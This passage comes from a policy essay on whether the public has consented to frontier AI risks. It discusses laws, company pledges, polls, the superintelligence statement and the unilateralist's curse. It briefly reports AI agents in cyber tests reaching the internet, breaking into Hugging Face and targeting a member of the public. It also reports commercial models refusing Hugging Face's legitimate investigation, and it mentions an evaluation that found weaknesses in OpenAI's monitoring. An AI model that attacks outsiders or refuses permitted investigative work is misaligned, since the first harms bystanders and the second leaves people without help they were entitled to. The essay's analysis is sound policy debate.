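| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, protected or given a particular benefit<br>15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

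Condition 11 replaces individual consent with collective approval. A majority could use that approval to sacrifice a minority, so the conditions that follow give people a say, a way out and a fair share of the benefits.

The July tests were an attempt to meet condition 1, since a sealed test lets researchers learn about a risk without exposing society to it. When the agents reached the internet, the laboratory test became a social experiment that met very few of the other conditions. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was a failure to meet condition 9. Hugging Face was not informed, could not withdraw and had no influence on the test.

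The ability to withdraw is the condition that AI meets least well. Someone who stops using a chatbot is still exposed to the risk that other people's AI agents might attack their bank. A government can partly make up for this by taking more care over approval and compensation.

Van de Poel lets other moral reasons override any of the conditions, so they are not a checklist. That is sensible for a general framework, but a developer and its critics could both cite it. Condition 8 also seems too weak for the largest risks. It requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can calculate the ratio of benefit to risk for a technology this new. But almost any useful product would pass that test, including one with a small chance of killing millions of people.

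### Laws, accords and company promises

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to condition 11. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable new general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. In some real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, as in medical research. But testers can ask for consent only from people they know are involved, so they would not ask the owners of a database that an agent came across unexpectedly.

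California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of its definitions of an incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count. The reports also go to the state rather than to whoever was harmed. Requiring developers to tell affected outsiders within a few days would be a small addition, and it would have helped Hugging Face.

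The US federal government has relied on promises from technology companies. President Trump met technology leaders at the White House in September 2026 and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no penalty.

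Companies' own policies are even easier to change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite acknowledges that many readers saw the policy as a way of "binding ourselves to the mast", though the company could always revise it. The public therefore never had a Ulysses contract to rely on.

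Independent evaluators can check what companies say, which helps legislatures that cannot judge such claims by themselves. In October 2026 METR reported that a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new weaknesses, and in November it reviewed part of Anthropic's latest risk report. But an evaluator who finds that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster has no more right than the developer to accept that chance for everyone else. Testing also creates risks, as when agents run by the UK AI Security Institute, an independent evaluator, targeted a member of the public.

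### What public buy-in would mean

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

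The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But they chose to sign, so we can't infer from their number what everyone else thinks.

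The two conditions are separate because scientists can say how large a risk is, but the people who would bear it should decide whether it is worth taking. The summit position that David Baltimore quoted to He Jiankui similarly required both safety and broad social agreement.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", or with the second condition, which, as worded, would forbid even a system that every scientist thought safe until the public wanted it.

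The statement does not define "strong public buy-in", which could mean 51 per cent in a poll, a vote in one parliament or agreement among most of the world's governments. A supporter could answer that one sentence has to leave the details to lawmakers, but those details affect who gets a say. A referendum in the United States, for example, would exclude people in Kenya who would face the same danger.

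A citizens' assembly is one way to find out what people think after they have studied a question. Ireland used one before its referendum on abortion. Ninety-nine randomly chosen citizens heard experts and advocates over several weekends and voted for reform in 2017. Parliament then proposed a constitutional amendment, which about 66 per cent of voters approved in 2018. The assembly helped prepare the decision, but voters made it themselves, so its members did not consent on behalf of the Irish public. No such vote followed the Canadian panels on xenotransplantation.

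The Irish process took well over a year, and an AI developer might release several models in that time. An assembly would therefore do better to set conditions than to judge particular products. For example, it could decide how much risk of mass death is acceptable and who must prove that a model's risk is below that limit.

### What the polls asked

Polls are much quicker, and several have measured Americans' views on AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults just before it launched the statement. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos conducted the third survey in the table.

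| Poll | Question or statement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable | 64% agreed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development | 5% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27% and 8% |
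| AP-NORC, September 2026 | How important is it for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 80% said "extremely" or "very" |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, autumn 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, autumn 2026 | Is AI good or bad for you personally? | 50% good, 49% bad |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, autumn 2026 | Is there a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% said yes |

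Only 5 per cent of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll supported fast, unregulated development, but the rest included people who wanted development to continue under strict rules. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, therefore overstated the result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's fuller analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both positions, so a government can't use the poll to choose between them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

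Measured support also depends on how the question is worded. Older YouGov polling found 58 to 61 per cent in favour of a pause on some kinds of AI research. Rethink Priorities later asked about such a pause after telling respondents that some technology leaders supported it and others disagreed, and estimated support at 51 per cent.

The pollsters did not ask people whether they accepted a particular risk in return for a particular benefit, so these polls can't show that the public has refused consent. But they are good evidence against the claim that the public has tacitly consented.

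### The case for going ahead

Every innovation imposes risks on people who did not ask for it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog by the philosopher John Danaher, discusses van de Poel's argument by comparing the iPhone with a revolutionary cancer drug. The drug would need a decade of trials, whereas Apple just started selling the phone. Danaher and van de Poel ask why we are so relaxed about phones. But if Apple had needed the approval of everyone whose life the phone might change, there would be no smartphones, and most people are glad to have one.

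Democracies already leave decisions about risk to elected governments, and choosing not to restrict AI is also a decision. President Trump has argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Voters who disagree can vote against his party, as with any other policy. It would be odd to give a poll or a petition more authority than an election.

The strongest argument against delaying advanced AI is that people who are ill now have not consented to wait. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Those who died would be third parties to the decision, as the victims of an AI accident would be.

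Restrictions can also hurt the bystanders they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used a freely available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead. If each test required months of committee meetings, testers might not discover a dangerous ability until after the model was on sale.

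These are good arguments, and the last is a reason to review tests quickly. The argument from past innovation is weaker. Smartphones spread over several years, and schools that disliked the effects could ban them. A technology whose worst outcome is an epidemic or a loss of human control may not give anyone time to react. Hansson's requirement that a risk be part of a fair exchange is also easier to meet for phones, because most people exposed to the harms can also use them.

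An election gives a government authority to decide for its own citizens, even when polls show that most of them disagree. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but he still has his mandate. That mandate does not allow him to accept a risk for the rest of the world. A government that hasn't considered a risk is in a different position, because nobody can hold it to account for a decision it never made.

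The argument about patients depends on how much risk a delay removes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. A one-year delay that led to 600,000 deaths would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by 0.0075 percentage points, or about one in 13,000. Someone who puts the danger at several per cent will think a useful year of safety research could easily achieve that, while someone who puts it at one in a million will think the delay would cause far more deaths than it prevented. On either view, the delay would save no lives if nobody learned anything during it.

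Patients also don't need every kind of AI. The statement's supporters want to keep building tools for medicine and other specific problems, and a ban limited to superintelligence would allow that. It might still slow some cures if the most general systems turn out to be the best at research. A society that made patients wait for cures to protect itself would owe them something in return, as Nozick thought, and funding other medical research would be a good start.

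### Ten developers and one dangerous step

Even if every developer tried hard to protect the public, the number of developers would be a problem. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

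When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose ten AI developers are considering a step that is in fact unsafe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one takes the step is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65 per cent.

Bringing that down to 10 per cent would require each developer to be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. A vote requiring at least six of the ten to approve the step would work much better, with about a one in 7,000 chance of a mistake.

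But errors are rarely independent. Developers hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use many of the same tests. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw causes all ten to err, and that otherwise each errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time. Each developer's overall error rate is still 10 per cent, but the results are very different from those of fully independent errors.

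| How the errors are related | At least one developer goes ahead | At least six judge the step safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| Partly shared | 45% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

The 65 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the chance that somebody goes ahead. More seriously, the independence assumption hides the fact that a vote gives little protection against a mistake everyone shares. An example came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had all failed to watch their cyber tests closely enough to stop them in time, and Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. If the three had voted in June on whether such tests were safe, all of them might well have voted yes.

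The calculation also treats the decisions as simultaneous, but once one developer has gone ahead, the others have a commercial reason to persuade themselves that the step was safe. There will also be many steps. With five steps and independent errors, the chance that somebody takes at least one unsafe step is over 99 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of such a group defer to one another to some extent, by talking, by voting or by treating the others' reluctance as evidence. A developer that finds nine competent rivals have declined to take a step should suspect that it has missed something. They also point out that giving every member a veto can block steps that are safe. Requiring everyone's consent creates the same risk, because anyone can refuse. If each of ten developers could veto a safe step, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous,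 there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them blocked it.

Some developers seem to want a joint decision. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a letter asking for government help to build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has since said that such a mechanism should be lawful and verifiable. Lawfulness matters because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, and verification matters because a developer won't wait unless it can check that the others are waiting too.

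Who gets a vote would matter as much as the voting rule. Ten developers share blind spots and an interest in going ahead. Some votes should go to people who would bear the risk without sharing the profits, and evaluators whose tests differ from the developers' should advise them.
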